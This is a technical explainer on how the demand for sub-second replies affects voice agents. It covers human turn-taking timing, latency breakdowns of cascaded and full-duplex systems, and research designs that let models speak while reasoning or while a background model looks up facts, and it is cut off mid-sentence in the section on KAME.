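# Speaking before checking: how the demand for fast replies affects the accuracy of voice agents

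## Why are voice agents expected to answer within about a second?

A voice agent is an AI system that holds a spoken conversation and may look up information or carry out tasks during it. Companies use voice agents to answer customer-service lines, phone patients and negotiate prices. The voice button in chat apps uses the same technology. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT by voice or dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026).

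Suppose a caller asks a clinic's voice agent what a first visit will cost. The agent sends a request to the clinic's price database but tells the caller 120 dollars before getting a result. The record arrives a second later and lists the price as 180 dollars.

Engineers call a model's request to outside software, such as this database, a tool call. The sentence about 120 dollars is a premature claim, a statement the agent presents as fact before finishing the lookup or reasoning that would support it. A second or two of silence would have prevented the error. Designers try hard to avoid that silence, and usually justify this by citing the timing of human conversation.

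### How quickly people answer each other

Anthropologists had long reported that some cultures converse much more slowly than others. Stivers and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, using video recordings of natural conversation in ten languages, from those of small indigenous communities to major world languages. They measured the time between the end of a yes/no question and the start of the response. The mean was 208 ms, according to the review *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, with Japanese speakers fastest at 7 ms and Danish speakers slowest at 469 ms. In all ten languages, people avoided both overlap and long silence. Confirmations came faster than disconfirmations, and responses came sooner when the questioner was looking at the person answering.

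The coders counted nods and audible in-breaths as the start of a response, so the gaps they measured are shorter than those a telephone caller would hear, as Levinson and Torreira (2015) note in their review, *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*. They also analyzed 348 English telephone conversations, about 38 hours of talk, and found that the most common gap was still between 100 and 200 ms. About 30% of speaker changes had no gap because the second speaker came in slightly early. In three other collections of recordings that they review, between 70% and 82% of speaker changes happened within 500 ms. A full second's pause between two people is unusual, but it does happen.

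Other studies report different numbers, but the overall pattern is broadly the same. *Human turn-taking development* cites a later study of 24 languages with an average of only 59 ms, while *Expanded transition spaces* describes a slower pace in Garrwa, an Aboriginal Australian language. The timing of answers to questions seems to be typical of conversation in general. *The intersection of turn-taking and repair* cites a comparison in Dutch that found no significant difference between the timing of answers and that of other speaker changes.

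A gap of 200 ms is puzzling because people need longer than that to plan a reply. In the picture-naming experiments that Levinson and Torreira review, speakers take about 600 ms to prepare one word: about 175 ms to settle on the concept, 75 ms to retrieve the word, 80 ms to retrieve its sounds, 125 ms to divide it into syllables, and 145 ms to prepare to articulate it. Speakers need about 1,500 ms to begin describing a simple scene, such as a boy kicking a ball.

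People make up the difference by planning their reply while the other person is still talking. In the telephone calls, the average stretch of unbroken speech lasted 1,680 ms, which leaves time to do this. Levinson and Torreira describe a quiz experiment that recorded participants' brain activity as they heard questions. Some questions gave enough information to answer early ("Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?") and others only at the very end. Activity associated with producing speech appeared within 500 ms of the point when a participant could know the answer, even when the question had not finished. On their account, the next speaker then holds back the prepared words until a cue, such as a lengthened final syllable, shows that the turn is ending.

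Listeners would reply too slowly if they waited for silence. Consonants such as "p" and "t" contain brief silences, so a listener needs about 200 ms to be sure that the other person has stopped. Producing even a prepared vowel takes at least another 200 ms, and choosing between two prepared responses brings the total to about 550 ms. Yet many voice agents wait until they detect silence before they begin to compose a reply.

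### What a longer silence means

Listeners read meaning into a late answer. In one telephone call that Levinson and Torreira quote, a man asks whether the other person will be in the office on Monday, hears nothing for two seconds, and answers his own question with "Probably not."

Roberts, Margutti and Takano (2011), in *Judgments concerning the valence of inter-turn silence*, tested this reading by altering telephone dialogues so that the silence before a reply lasted 0, 600 or 1,200 ms. Native speakers of English, Italian and Japanese then rated how willing the person replying was to grant a request or how much that person agreed with an opinion. In all three languages, the ratings fell as the silence grew. In recordings of real conversation, too, gaps of 700 ms or more tend to come before refusals and other unwelcome replies.

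The dialogues were modelled on a call between friends, so the result does not show that callers hear reluctance when a machine is slow to reply. But it gives designers a reason to worry about a clinic agent that pauses for two seconds after someone asks for an appointment.

The one-second target for voice agents is a design choice rather than a finding from turn-taking studies. One second is about five times the typical human gap and longer than the 600 to 700 ms at which silence between people starts to suggest a problem. The target looks like a compromise between what callers are used to and what the technology can deliver. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, Uberti and Malkani (2026) describe the aim of OpenAI's voice system as "the sub-second responsiveness that humans expect from conversation". In *Building voice AI that can keep up with real conversations*,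 Lukacsy and Jain of Cisco also aim for less than a second on real telephone lines, and they too cite the few hundred milliseconds that people leave between turns.

*EVA-Bench* (2026), a test suite for voice agents, allows replies to take longer than a second. It counts a reply as late from 2.75 seconds, or from 4 seconds when the turn involves a tool call. It counts a reply as early if it comes in under 200 ms, though 200 ms is an ordinary gap between two people talking.

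### Three ways to build a voice agent

The cascaded pipeline is the oldest of the current designs. A speech recogniser turns the caller's audio into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. A separate component, the turn detector, decides when the caller has finished speaking. Developers like cascades because they can measure and replace each part. However, the delays from each part add up, and tone of voice is lost when speech is converted to text. Streaming saves some time by letting the synthesiser start on the first words of the reply while the language model is still generating the rest.

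A single speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio, which removes the handoffs between models and keeps information that a transcript would drop. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode worked this way. It was faster than the cascade before it, but it still took discrete turns, and the large model could not start replying until a small turn detector signaled that the user had finished. Uberti and Malkani explain that triggering too early cuts the user off, while triggering too late delays the reply.

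A full-duplex model can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI's GPT‑Live, which replaced Advanced Voice Mode as the default in ChatGPT in July 2026, processes incoming audio continuously and chooses many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause or call a tool. It needs no separate turn detector. It passes web searches and harder reasoning to a second model and can keep talking while it waits. Developers have had access since September, with support for telephone calls (OpenAI, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026).

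### Spending the second

Response delay is the time between the end of the caller's last word and the moment the caller hears the agent. The example below breaks down this delay for one phone call. It uses a cascade because a cascade's stages can be measured.

Lukacsy and Jain give a vendor's own figure of about 500 ms for the telephone network. The figures for most other stages come from *The Voice Agent Latency Playbook* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It reports timings from 36 turns with a small open model. Detecting the end of the speaker's turn took a median of 554 ms in that test, mostly because the software waits for half a second of silence by default.

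Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, found that the speech recogniser needed about 230 ms but ran while the turn detector was still checking whether the caller had finished speaking. In more than 99% of replies the recogniser finished first, so it added nothing to the wait.

| Stage | Without a tool call (ms) | With a tool call (ms) |
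|---|---|---|
| Telephone network | 500 | 500 |
| End-of-turn detection | 550 | 550 |
| Speech recognition (about 230 ms, in parallel) | 0 | 0 |
| Language model composes the tool call | – | 910 |
| Tool runs | – | 210 |
| Language model produces first words of the reply | 570 | 590 |
| Speech synthesis produces first audio | 240 | 250 |
| **Total** | **1,860** | **3,010** |

The network and the turn detector use up the whole second before the language model has produced a word. This total is only a rough guide, because the figures come from different systems and medians do not strictly add. It is not too pessimistic, though, since the faster of the two cascades that Popoca Moran and colleagues tested took a median of 1,807 ms for replies that didn't use a tool, even without a telephone network.

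Detection errors can also delay replies. For 31% of replies in the other cascade, the detector wrongly predicted that the speaker had more to say and waited its maximum of 2.5 seconds instead of the usual 0.6.

Now the caller asks what a visit costs. The tool takes only about 210 ms in this example. Most of the extra time comes from running the language model twice, first to choose a tool and write the request, and then to put the result into words. The first pass is slower because the model has to process the conversation so far and the descriptions of all its tools. If the agent stays silent throughout, the caller waits about three seconds. Hugging Face's article rests on only 13 turns with tools, but Popoca Moran and colleagues found nearly the same added delay, between 0.9 and 1.1 seconds per tool call, in every design they tested. That delay was larger than any difference between the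 designs.

Slower tools push the delay far beyond the target of about one second. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) gives the example of a web search that takes about ten seconds, where the user hears the first audio 17 seconds after finishing the question. Starting the search while the user was still speaking cut this delay to 8 seconds, which is still about eight times the target.

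Designers can make up time at other stages. Cisco's agent prepares the opening of its answer before the customer has finished speaking, so the language model adds almost no delay afterwards. Lukacsy and Jain call the result sub-second, but they report about 1.3 seconds on real telephone lines. *Voice-Light* (2026), a research cascade that also begins generating early, reached a median of 758 ms over 36 turns. That was measured when the server sent its first audio, so it excludes the time the audio took to reach the listener.

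### What listeners waited in 2026

Published delays often cover only part of the wait, but Popoca Moran and colleagues measured all of it. Their program acted as a trucking company negotiating a freight rate and played the same recorded Spanish lines to three voice agents: two cascades, built with the open-source frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit, and GPT‑Live. It timed each reply from the end of the recording to the first speech the listener would hear. The table shows the results alongside those of the smaller Hugging Face test. The 95th percentile is the delay that one reply in twenty exceeds.

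| System | Replies measured | Share with a tool call | Median delay | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade in Hugging Face's test | 23 | none | 1.4 s | 3.4 s |
| Pipecat cascade (Popoca Moran and colleagues) | 558 | 65% | 2.6 s | 4.6 s |
| LiveKit cascade (Popoca Moran and colleagues) | 536 | 65% | 3.1 s | 4.6 s |
| GPT‑Live (Popoca Moran and colleagues) | 563 | 33% | 2.4 s | 4.8 s |

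None of these systems had a median reply time that met a one-second target. GPT‑Live's lead over Pipecat was too small to distinguish from zero, and Pipecat was faster on replies that didn't use a tool.

OpenAI publishes a figure of 0.8 seconds for GPT‑Live, a third of the 2.4 seconds that the listener waited. The two figures can both be right because they measure different intervals. The model's own timestamps show that it began its answer 800 ms after the speaker's last word, in line with the published figure. Carrying the audio through the network and OpenAI's service took roughly another 1.4 seconds, which the timestamps don't include. The cascades' self-reported delays were also too short, by 9% for Pipecat and 22% for LiveKit. A stated target and a measured delay are therefore comparable only if both are timed between the same two points.

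Other measurements from 2026 were also well above a second. In *TASTE2*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that their research system took a mean of 2.7 seconds to produce its first audio. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) tested agents on spoken requests that required tools and contained natural hesitations. Task completion times ranged from 4.25 seconds for Google's Gemini Live 3.1 to about 10 seconds for a cascade, which took 8.8 seconds to say its first word. Those tests date from April, before GPT‑Live.

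Median reply times also hide the slow replies that callers are most likely to remember. Lai (2026), in *A simple fix for LLM tail latency*, describes a telephone agent at the software company HOAi whose language model usually responds within 1.5 seconds but occasionally takes 10 to 20. A typical call there has 20 to 30 turns. If 1% of replies are very slow, and slow replies occur independently, about 22% of 25-turn calls will contain at least one long silence (1 − 0.99^25). On the same assumption of independence, a 25-turn call has a 72% chance of including at least one reply from the slowest 5%, which for the three agents in the freight test means a wait of more than four and a half seconds.

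Slow replies may not occur independently of one another. In Hugging Face's test, two slow language-model responses, which took 2.4 and 6.8 seconds, both came late in long conversations, when the model had the full history to process. If slow replies cluster this way, fewer calls will have any, but the long calls will have several.

HOAi's remedy was to send every request twice and use whichever response came back first. In a replay of 50 real requests, the slowest first word arrived after 1.2 seconds, compared with 4.2 seconds on a paid priority service. The median stayed at about 0.6 seconds. Fifty requests are too few for firm conclusions about a delay that happens once in a hundred requests, and duplicating the request to the language model does not speed up a slow database.

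The other way to shorten the silence is to start talking before the result arrives. GPT‑Live did this in 79 of the 121 replies where it was waiting for a tool to return a price or a form of compensation, starting a median of 653 ms before the result. This early speech is sometimes only a filler phrase such as "let me check". But Popoca Moran and colleagues warn that a model that speaks while it waits can also say things the tool has not confirmed, and the clinic's 120 dollars would be one example.

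## How can one model speak while it is still reasoning?

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from the question and the reply so far, picks one and adds it to the reply. For a question x and a reply of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole reply is the product of these steps:

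P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The model never goes back to change a token. Suppose the clinic's agent has started with "A first visit costs". The most likely next words are a price, even if the agent has not looked one up. Once it has generated "120 dollars", that figure is part of the input to every later step, and the model tends to continue consistently with it. With streaming, the caller may already have heard the figure by then, and speech cannot be deleted the way text in a chat window can.

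A model can avoid the problem by reasoning before it speaks. It writes out its working in hidden tokens, known as a chain of thought, and starts the reply only when the working is complete, so nobody hears the mistakes it fixes along the way. In *STITCH*, Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one speech-to-speech model to answer either with or without hidden reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, it got 62% right with reasoning and 37% without.

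A version that always reasoned in full before speaking wrote an average of 360 hidden tokens per GSM8K question, which means 4.5 seconds of silence at the hardware's speed of 80 tokens a second. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (Ao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports 12.8 seconds of silence from a model running at half that speed.

Cutting the reasoning short can create other problems. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) reports that when a user forced text models to answer early, their accuracy on maths problems fell. On harder tasks, the models often carried on reasoning inside the answer, which could grow to ten times its normal length. If a voice agent did this, the listener would have to sit through all the extra reasoning.

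### How much reasoning fits behind a second of speech

The newer designs rely on models generating tokens faster than a loudspeaker plays them. The model that Chiang and colleagues used produces speech in chunks of 39 tokens, of which 13 are text and 26 are speech tokens, which encode the sound itself. A chunk plays for about two seconds but takes only half a second to generate. In two seconds the model can generate 160 tokens. After the 39 needed for the next chunk, that leaves room for 121 hidden reasoning tokens, or about 60 per second of audio.

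Speech stays continuous as long as this holds:

hidden tokens + text tokens + speech tokens ≤ tokens per second × seconds of audio

A GSM8K question needs 360 tokens of reasoning, which take about six seconds of speech to generate at 60 hidden tokens a second. A typical spoken answer to one of these questions lasts about eleven seconds, so the model can finish reasoning before it finishes speaking.

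There is less spare time at the start because the first chunk plays for only 1.6 seconds. That leaves room for about 99 hidden tokens, and Chiang and colleagues settled on 100 per chunk. A faster processor would allow about 158, while slower hardware would leave gaps in the speech unless the model reasoned in shorter pieces. With pieces of 80 tokens, the model kept about 90% of its accuracy.

None of this spare time helps with the opening words, because it begins only once there is speech to play.

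### Alternating between thought and speech

STITCH has two versions. In the think-first version, the model writes 100 hidden tokens and then the first chunk of speech. While that chunk plays, it writes the next 100 hidden tokens and the next chunk, repeating this until the reply is complete. In the speak-first version, the model writes a chunk of speech first and starts reasoning while that chunk plays. At 80 tokens a second, the first chunk is ready after about 0.5 seconds in the speak-first version and 1.7 seconds in the think-first version. If the model finishes all its reasoning before speaking, the first chunk takes about five seconds on GSM8K.

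To train the model, Chiang and colleagues collected about 400,000 examples of dialogue, maths and factual questions, each with written reasoning and a spoken reply. They split the reasoning into 100-token pieces, placed these between the chunks of speech, and fine-tuned the model to produce the combined sequence. They dropped any example whose reasoning would have continued after the reply ended, so the model learned to finish reasoning before it finished speaking.

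The speech seems to depend on the hidden reasoning. The spoken answers improved when the researchers swapped in reasoning from stronger text models and got worse when they used reasoning from a weak one.

*Mini-Omni-Reasoner* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) switches between reasoning and speech much more often, with two spoken tokens for every eight hidden reasoning tokens. It starts from a model that generates about 100 tokens a second. Smooth speech needs at most 20, which leaves 80 for reasoning.

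Alternating between hidden and spoken tokens does not guarantee that each spoken token comes immediately after the reasoning that supports it, although *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) describes the design that way. Eight hidden tokens are only a few words, so the model may start to speak a result before it has worked it out. Xie and colleagues call this overshooting and try to prevent it through the training data. In their examples, the hidden stream starts on the problem at once, while the spoken stream opens with a softening phrase or some context. A GPT-based checker then discards examples in which an answer comes before the reasoning behind it.

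The resulting dataset has three million spoken maths problems. Training has five stages. The model first learns to take in audio, then to reason about maths in the ordinary way, then to alternate between reasoning and answering in text, then to do the same when the questions are spoken, and finally to produce speech.

### Keeping the reasoning in one piece

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind-Paced Speaking* that constantly switching between reasoning and speaking damages both. They run two copies of the same model side by side. One copy reasons without interruption. After every 80 reasoning tokens, the other receives all the reasoning so far and the words it has already spoken, then generates the next stretch of speech.

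In one of the test questions, Robin's hair is 16 inches long, he cuts off 11 inches, and it then grows by 12. In the speak-first version, the speaking copy begins "Robin's hair started at 16 inches. He cut off 11" before it has any reasoning to use. Meanwhile, the reasoning copy calculates that 5 inches are left before the speaking copy has to say so. It also reaches the final answer of 17 inches before the speaking copy does.

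The speaking copy has to be trained on unfinished reasoning, so Wu and colleagues took worked solutions, deleted everything after a random step, and trained the model to produce the complete, correct reply from what remained. This teaches the model to continue sensibly from partial reasoning. It may also teach the model to state results that the reasoning has not yet reached, since the correct reply contains them.

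Other designs let the speech pause when the reasoning falls behind. *Asynchronous Reasoning* (Yakushev, Babina and colleagues, 2025) does this with existing text models and no extra training. At least every 20 reasoning tokens, the software inserts a question about whether the current thoughts are enough to write the next paragraph. If "no" is more likely than "yes" as the next token, the reply pauses. The first visible token arrives within five seconds instead of minutes, though the researchers acknowledge that the model sometimes misjudges when to pause. A follow-up paper, *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026), includes an example agent whose speaking part summarises each paragraph of reasoning once it is complete.

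In *Think, Verbalize, then Speak* (Woo, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a separate small model decides when to speak. It reads the reasoning line by line and after each line either waits for more or produces a short summary for the synthesiser. To create its training data, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini solve about 11,500 questions, summarise each solution in plain speech, and insert each part of the summary after the reasoning it covers. The small model starts its first summary after a median of 2.7 seconds, compared with 8.1 seconds when it waits for all the reasoning. This is slower than speaking before reasoning, but the opening usually follows at least one line of reasoning.

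### Shorter reasoning, and reasoning aloud

Work in 2026 has tried to control how long each piece of hidden reasoning lasts. Du, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-while-speaking*, alternate short stretches of reasoning with spoken sentences, starting with reasoning. They first fine-tuned a small speech model on about 12,000 maths and logic examples with four times as much reasoning as speech. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a question and training favours those that earn the highest reward. Part of the reward depends on the length L of each stretch of reasoning, in words, compared with a target T:

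reward = max(0, 1 − ((L − T) / (T/2))²)

A stretch of exactly the target length earns 1, and one 50% too long or too short earns 0. With a target of 20 words, a stretch of 25 would earn 0.75. The model also earns a reward for a correct final answer and, only if the answer is correct, another for fluent wording. In a comparison on maths alone, the length reward cut total reasoning from 129 tokens to 105 without reducing accuracy.

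Ao and colleagues, at Meta, instead let the listener hear selected steps of the reasoning. Their main model reasons silently and signals when it has reached a preliminary conclusion. A much smaller attached model then produces a short spoken update. The first update comes straight after the question, before any reasoning. If the speech runs out while the main model is still reasoning, the software triggers another update. When the reasoning ends, the software cancels any updates it has not yet turned into sound. The researchers trained all the parts together on about 200,000 in-house dialogues.

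This cut silence during reasoning from 12.8 seconds to 0.4. But the answer probably comes later than it would after a silence, because the model keeps giving updates for an average of 4.3 seconds after it is ready to answer. Raters still preferred the talking version to the silent one 85% of the time in blind comparisons on 50 problems.

### Accuracy against both alternatives

The table compares each design with a model that skips hidden reasoning and with one that finishes reasoning before it speaks. The Spoken-MQA test has about 2,270 spoken maths questions. Most are word problems, and Ao and colleagues used only those.

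| Design | Test | No hidden reasoning (%) | Speaking while reasoning (%) | Full reasoning first (%) | Delay, compared with full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues, speak-first | Five maths sets | 63.0 | 78.0 | 79.1 | 39 tokens; about 400 on GSM8K |
| Xie and colleagues | Spoken-MQA | 63.7 | 68.6 | not tested | 8 extra tokens; no comparison |
| Wu and colleagues, speak-first | Spoken-MQA | 70.6 | 92.8 | 93.0 | 0 extra tokens; 762 |
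| Wu and colleagues, think-first | Spoken-MQA | 70.6 | 93.9 | 93.0 | 80 extra tokens; 762 |
| Woo and colleagues | GSM8K | 68.7 | 92.7 | 93.2 | 2.7 s; 8.1 s |
| Du and colleagues | Four maths and logic sets | 36.9 | 49.3 | 51.1 | "instant", not timed |
| Ao and colleagues | Spoken-MQA word problems | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.5 | 0.4 s of silence; 12.8 s |

Wherever the researchers also tested full reasoning without simultaneous speech, speaking while reasoning lowered scores by less than two percentage points on average. Every design scored higher than its version without hidden reasoning. The scores are not comparable between rows because the models, tests and baselines differ. Du and colleagues compared their model with one that speaks a brief line of reasoning. Xie and colleagues compared theirs with its starting model, which talks through its whole solution and uses 116 words where the new one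 uses 43. They also trained the new model on three million maths problems that the starting model never saw, so their gain may come more from the extra training than from alternating between reasoning and speaking.

The speak-first version lost more accuracy on hard questions than the averages suggest. On GSM8K, the hardest of the five sets that Chiang and colleagues used, it scored 56.7%, while full reasoning scored 64.9%. GSM8K has 1,310 questions and the smallest set has 109, but each set counts equally in the average.

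The speak-first version of Mind-Paced Speaking also did worse on the harder English part of URO-Bench, a test of general spoken conversation. It scored 74.8 out of 100, compared with 85.0 for think-first and 83.3 for full reasoning. There was almost no difference on the Chinese part.

### What the opening words rest on

Speak-first designs do well on word problems because their opening words usually contain little that could be wrong. Chiang and colleagues found that the first chunk tends to rephrase the question, as in "Claire makes a 3-egg omelette every morning". Wu and colleagues found the same in the first part of the hidden reasoning, which is why skipping it reduces accuracy so little.

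When a question is a bare sum, the model has no story to restate, so its opening words are more likely to contain the answer. On sums with long numbers, Wu's speak-first version scored 71.7%, compared with 88.4% for full reasoning and 34.1% for no reasoning. The think-first version, which reasoned for only 80 tokens before it spoke, scored 84.9%. Chiang's model generates 80 tokens in one second. Sums of all kinds make up only about 12% of Spoken-MQA, so the speak-first version's lower accuracy on long numbers barely affects its overall score.

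The clinic caller's question is more like a sum than a word problem. The agent can speak for about a second, saying "A first visit for a new patient costs", before it needs the figure.

A model can make a mistake even when restating a question. In an example from Ao and colleagues, a woman called Julia is rowing on a lake when her boat springs a leak. The first update, which comes before any reasoning, describes her as rowing back "after she got stuck", a detail that isn't in the question.

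A model can also begin its reply with a plan. *Plantain* (2025) trains text models to show the user a plan before they start on the problem. The first response came over 60% sooner than with full reasoning, and accuracy on maths and coding rose by about 6%. The plan doesn't include a result, but it may still commit the model to a poor method.

None of these researchers scored the opening separately. Chiang and colleagues came closest by using GPT-4o to look for results that the model spoke before they appeared in its reasoning. They found such results in 5% of GSM8K replies. In the example they print, the model says that Hannah will see 40% of the city's fireworks, "which is 120", before the hidden reasoning has done the multiplication. The reasoning then also arrives at 120, so this premature claim happened to be true, but the researchers do not report how many of the others were false.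 Xie and colleagues removed premature claims from their training data but do not report how often the trained model still makes them.

Marking only the final answer counts a reply as correct even if it opens with a wrong figure. If the wrong opening makes the final answer wrong too, the score records a mistake but not where it began. The best indirect measure of these opening errors is the accuracy gap between Wu's think-first and speak-first versions, which differ mainly in whether the opening has any reasoning behind it. On sums with long numbers the gap was 13 percentage points, and it includes only the errors that lasted to the end.

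Du and colleagues also scored fluency from 0 to 2, giving 0 to replies whose parts contradict each other, such as one where a loss of 48 units later becomes 32. Their final model averaged 1.83 on maths questions. At most 8.5% of its replies can have scored 0, because a larger share would pull the average below 1.83 even if all the others scored 2. This score would not catch a reply that is wrong but consistent throughout.

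### When a spoken step turns out to be wrong

When an agent reasons aloud, the user hears its intermediate steps as well as its opening. In the boat example, the question gives the shore as 64 seconds away. The hidden reasoning wrongly treats this as a typing error, and the agent announces that "the distance to the shore is actually 64 feet, not 64 seconds". The user corrects it, and the agent reaches the right answer of 16 litres of water. Ao and colleagues use this example to illustrate how hearing the steps could help a user catch a mistake early. They did not build or test the interruption, and a caller who didn't know the agent was wrong would have believed it.

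The design may also make such a mistake harder to correct. Before the main model writes its final answer, the software adds the spoken updates to the model's reasoning so that the answer will agree with what the listener has heard. A false update therefore becomes part of the input to every later token, just as "120 dollars" did.

Training gives the model little practice at speaking before the reasoning is finished. Ao and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write the example updates, giving it the final answer and telling it not to contradict that answer. The summaries that Woo and colleagues used also came from finished solutions. In live use, both systems speak before there is a final answer, so even a faithful summary can include a step that the reasoning model later rejects. Woo and colleagues argue that their small model adds no new factual risk because it only rephrases the reasoning, but that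 argument is fair only when the reasoning is complete.

How often this happens depends on how often a model's answer changes during reasoning. *Concise-9B* (2026) measured when a text model's answer stops changing. In half of cases, the answer was fixed within the first 36% of the reasoning, and the model spent the rest checking it. In the other half, the answer settled later or did not settle before the end. Wrong answers also often settled early, so a settled answer is not necessarily safe to speak. The reasoning was long, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, and the first third could take far longer than speaking any opening sentence.

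Neither Ao and colleagues nor Woo and colleagues report how many spoken steps were false. They could find out by checking each spoken claim against the model's hidden reasoning at that moment, much as Chiang and colleagues did, and then against the correct solution. The first check works only if the model reasons in words. *The Silent Thought* (2026) describes a full-duplex model that reasons in its internal numerical states instead, which adds no delay but leaves no written reasoning to compare with the speech.

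## How does a fast speaking model work with a slower model behind it?

Hidden reasoning can work out the length of Robin's hair, but it can't supply a price the model was never given. The clinic's agent has to look the price up, and many newer voice agents leave such lookups to a second model. The caller hears a fast speaking model, which keeps the conversation going. A slower background model reads a transcript, reasons, searches or calls tools, and sends back text for the speaking model to use.

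One large model could in principle do both jobs, but speaking in real time limits its size. Moshi, a full-duplex model that the Paris laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, has 7 billion parameters and must produce a new slice of audio every 80 ms. *MoshiRAG* (Chien, Orsini and colleagues, 2026) argues that a much larger model would get more facts right but need too much computing power to run at that pace. *KAME* (Kuroki, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) adds that a speech model also uses some of its capacity for speaking style and emotion, so a text model of the same size can learn more. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, Moshi gave a correct spoken answer 22.8% of the time. Gemma 3, a text model with 27 billion parameters, worked from a transcript and wrote correct notes for 73.7% of the questions.

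### One question, second by second

MoshiRAG connects Moshi to a text model or a search engine. Chien and colleagues trained Moshi to produce a hidden trigger token just before it starts replying to a question that needs outside facts. The software then waits half a second for the speech recogniser to complete the transcript, and sends the transcript to the text model or search engine. Moshi talks in the meantime. When the result arrives, an encoder compresses it to a quarter of its length, and the software feeds the compressed result to Moshi, one piece every 80 ms.

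The table gives a timeline of the clinic caller's question at typical MoshiRAG speeds. It assumes the result arrives 1.5 seconds after the trigger, which is slower than 90% of retrievals with Gemma 3, and the price record is 24 tokens long. The caller hears the price at 3.1 seconds, the average time at which MoshiRAG reached the key word of its answer.

| Time after the question ends | What the caller hears | Background system | What the speaking model has to go on |
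|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | "Let me check…" | Waits for the transcript | The question and its own training |
| 0.5 s | "…that for you." | Looks up the price | The question and its own training |
| 1.5 s | "For a new patient," | Returns the record | The first piece of the record |
| 2.0 s | "a first visit costs" | Finished | The whole record |
| 3.1 s | "180 dollars." | Finished | The whole record |

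For the first second and a half, Moshi has no more information about the price than an agent with no database. The scheme works because speakers rarely begin an answer with the fact the listener asked for. Many existing speech models take more than three seconds after the question to state it. Moshi alone took 2.1 seconds, so the longer openings in MoshiRAG delay the answer by about a second.

Moshi's training discourages it from naming a price after one second, but no component prevents it from doing so. Chien and colleagues used Gemma 3 to write about 1.9 million conversations, which they turned into 47,770 hours of synthetic speech. Each reply that needs outside facts has an opening that should not depend on them, followed by a main part that does. But the researchers say the speech before the result typically consists of a filler phrase and "a coarse answer" to the question. A coarse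 answer about a price, such as "around a hundred dollars", would be a premature claim.

The training examples also left out late results. The simulated wait never outlasted the opening, and in most examples the result arrived at least a second before the facts were due. This matches MoshiRAG's own retrievals, which almost always finished in time, but Moshi was not trained to fill the wait during a ten-second web search. The researchers withheld the result in a fifth of cases. If the target replies in those cases still contained the facts, Moshi may have learned to state facts it had not received.

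### A correct result can still come out wrong

Chien and colleagues scored both the text the background system returned and the answer Moshi then spoke. The table shows the results on four sets of spoken factual questions, with GPT-4.1 as the background model. HaluEval is the hardest of the four sets.

| Correct answers (%) | Llama Questions | Web Questions | TriviaQA | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
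| Moshi alone | 62.3 | 26.6 | 22.8 | 10.5 |
| Moshi with the new training but no retrieval | 61.2 | 37.0 | 29.7 | 18.7 |
| MoshiRAG, spoken answer | 80.6 | 68.9 | 78.2 | 51.3 |
| Text that GPT-4.1 returned to MoshiRAG | 87.8 | 77.7 | 86.8 | 61.2 |

Retrieval accounts for most of the improvement, since the new training alone helped far less. But the spoken answers were 7 to 10 percentage points less accurate than the background model's text. The gap was much larger when the researchers supplied HaluEval's own reference documents. These were correct for 97.2% of questions, but Moshi's spoken answers were correct for 65.1%. So the clinic's database could return 180 dollars in time, and the caller could still hear a different figure.

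The speech recogniser that transcribes questions for the background model also introduces errors. It got 11.5% of the words in the HaluEval questions wrong. With Gemma 3 as the background model, using perfect transcripts instead raised accuracy on that set from 36.3% to 50.8%.

Maths problems caused another difficulty. Gemma 3 solved 66.2% of the GSM8K problems, but Moshi spoke the right answer to only 33.9%. When the researchers had Gemma 3 summarise its text before sending it to Moshi, the spoken score rose to 51.2%. They suspect that Moshi had trouble using long working full of numbers and symbols.

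Go, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Context Spanning*, blame the compression, which they argue can blur exact values such as times and large numbers. Their system inserts the returned text into the speaking model's input uncompressed and in a single step. Processing 256 tokens took 62 ms, which fits between two slices of audio, but 600 tokens took 86 ms, which was slightly too long. With a newer Gemma model behind it, the system spoke the right answer to 62.5% of GSM8K problems, while the text it received was right for 70.4%. Compared with MoshiRAG using Gemma 3, it scored about the same on TriviaQA (68.9%) and worse on Web Questions. The two systems also differ in their background models and training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of compression, but it suggests that how text is passed to the speaking model matters most when the answer is a number.

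### KAME sends guidance all the time

In KAME, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI, a speech recogniser keeps sending the unfinished transcript to a background model while the user is speaking, without waiting for a trigger. Each time, the background model writes a complete candidate reply to what it has received so far. The software passes these candidates to the speaking model, an adapted version of Moshi, and gives priority to the newest one because it is based on the longest transcript. The speaking model produces a slice of audio every 80 ms, while new candidates arrive every 100 to 500 ms.

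KAME's speaking model can start its reply at any moment, and in at least half of the test sessions it started before the question had ended. The slower model can send a candidate answer to the complete question only after the question ends, and by then the speaking model has often started replying. KAME does not hold back the early words until that candidate arrives, or compare them with it before the user hears them.

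Recordings of ordinary conversation contain no such guidance, so Kuroki and colleagues had to invent it. They built 56,582 synthetic dialogues from three sets of questions: MMLU-Pro, which covers academic subjects, GSM8K, and HSSBench, which covers the humanities and social sciences. A separate language model then wrote the guidance that a background model might have sent at each point in the user's speech. How much help it got depended on the share of the user's words spoken so far:

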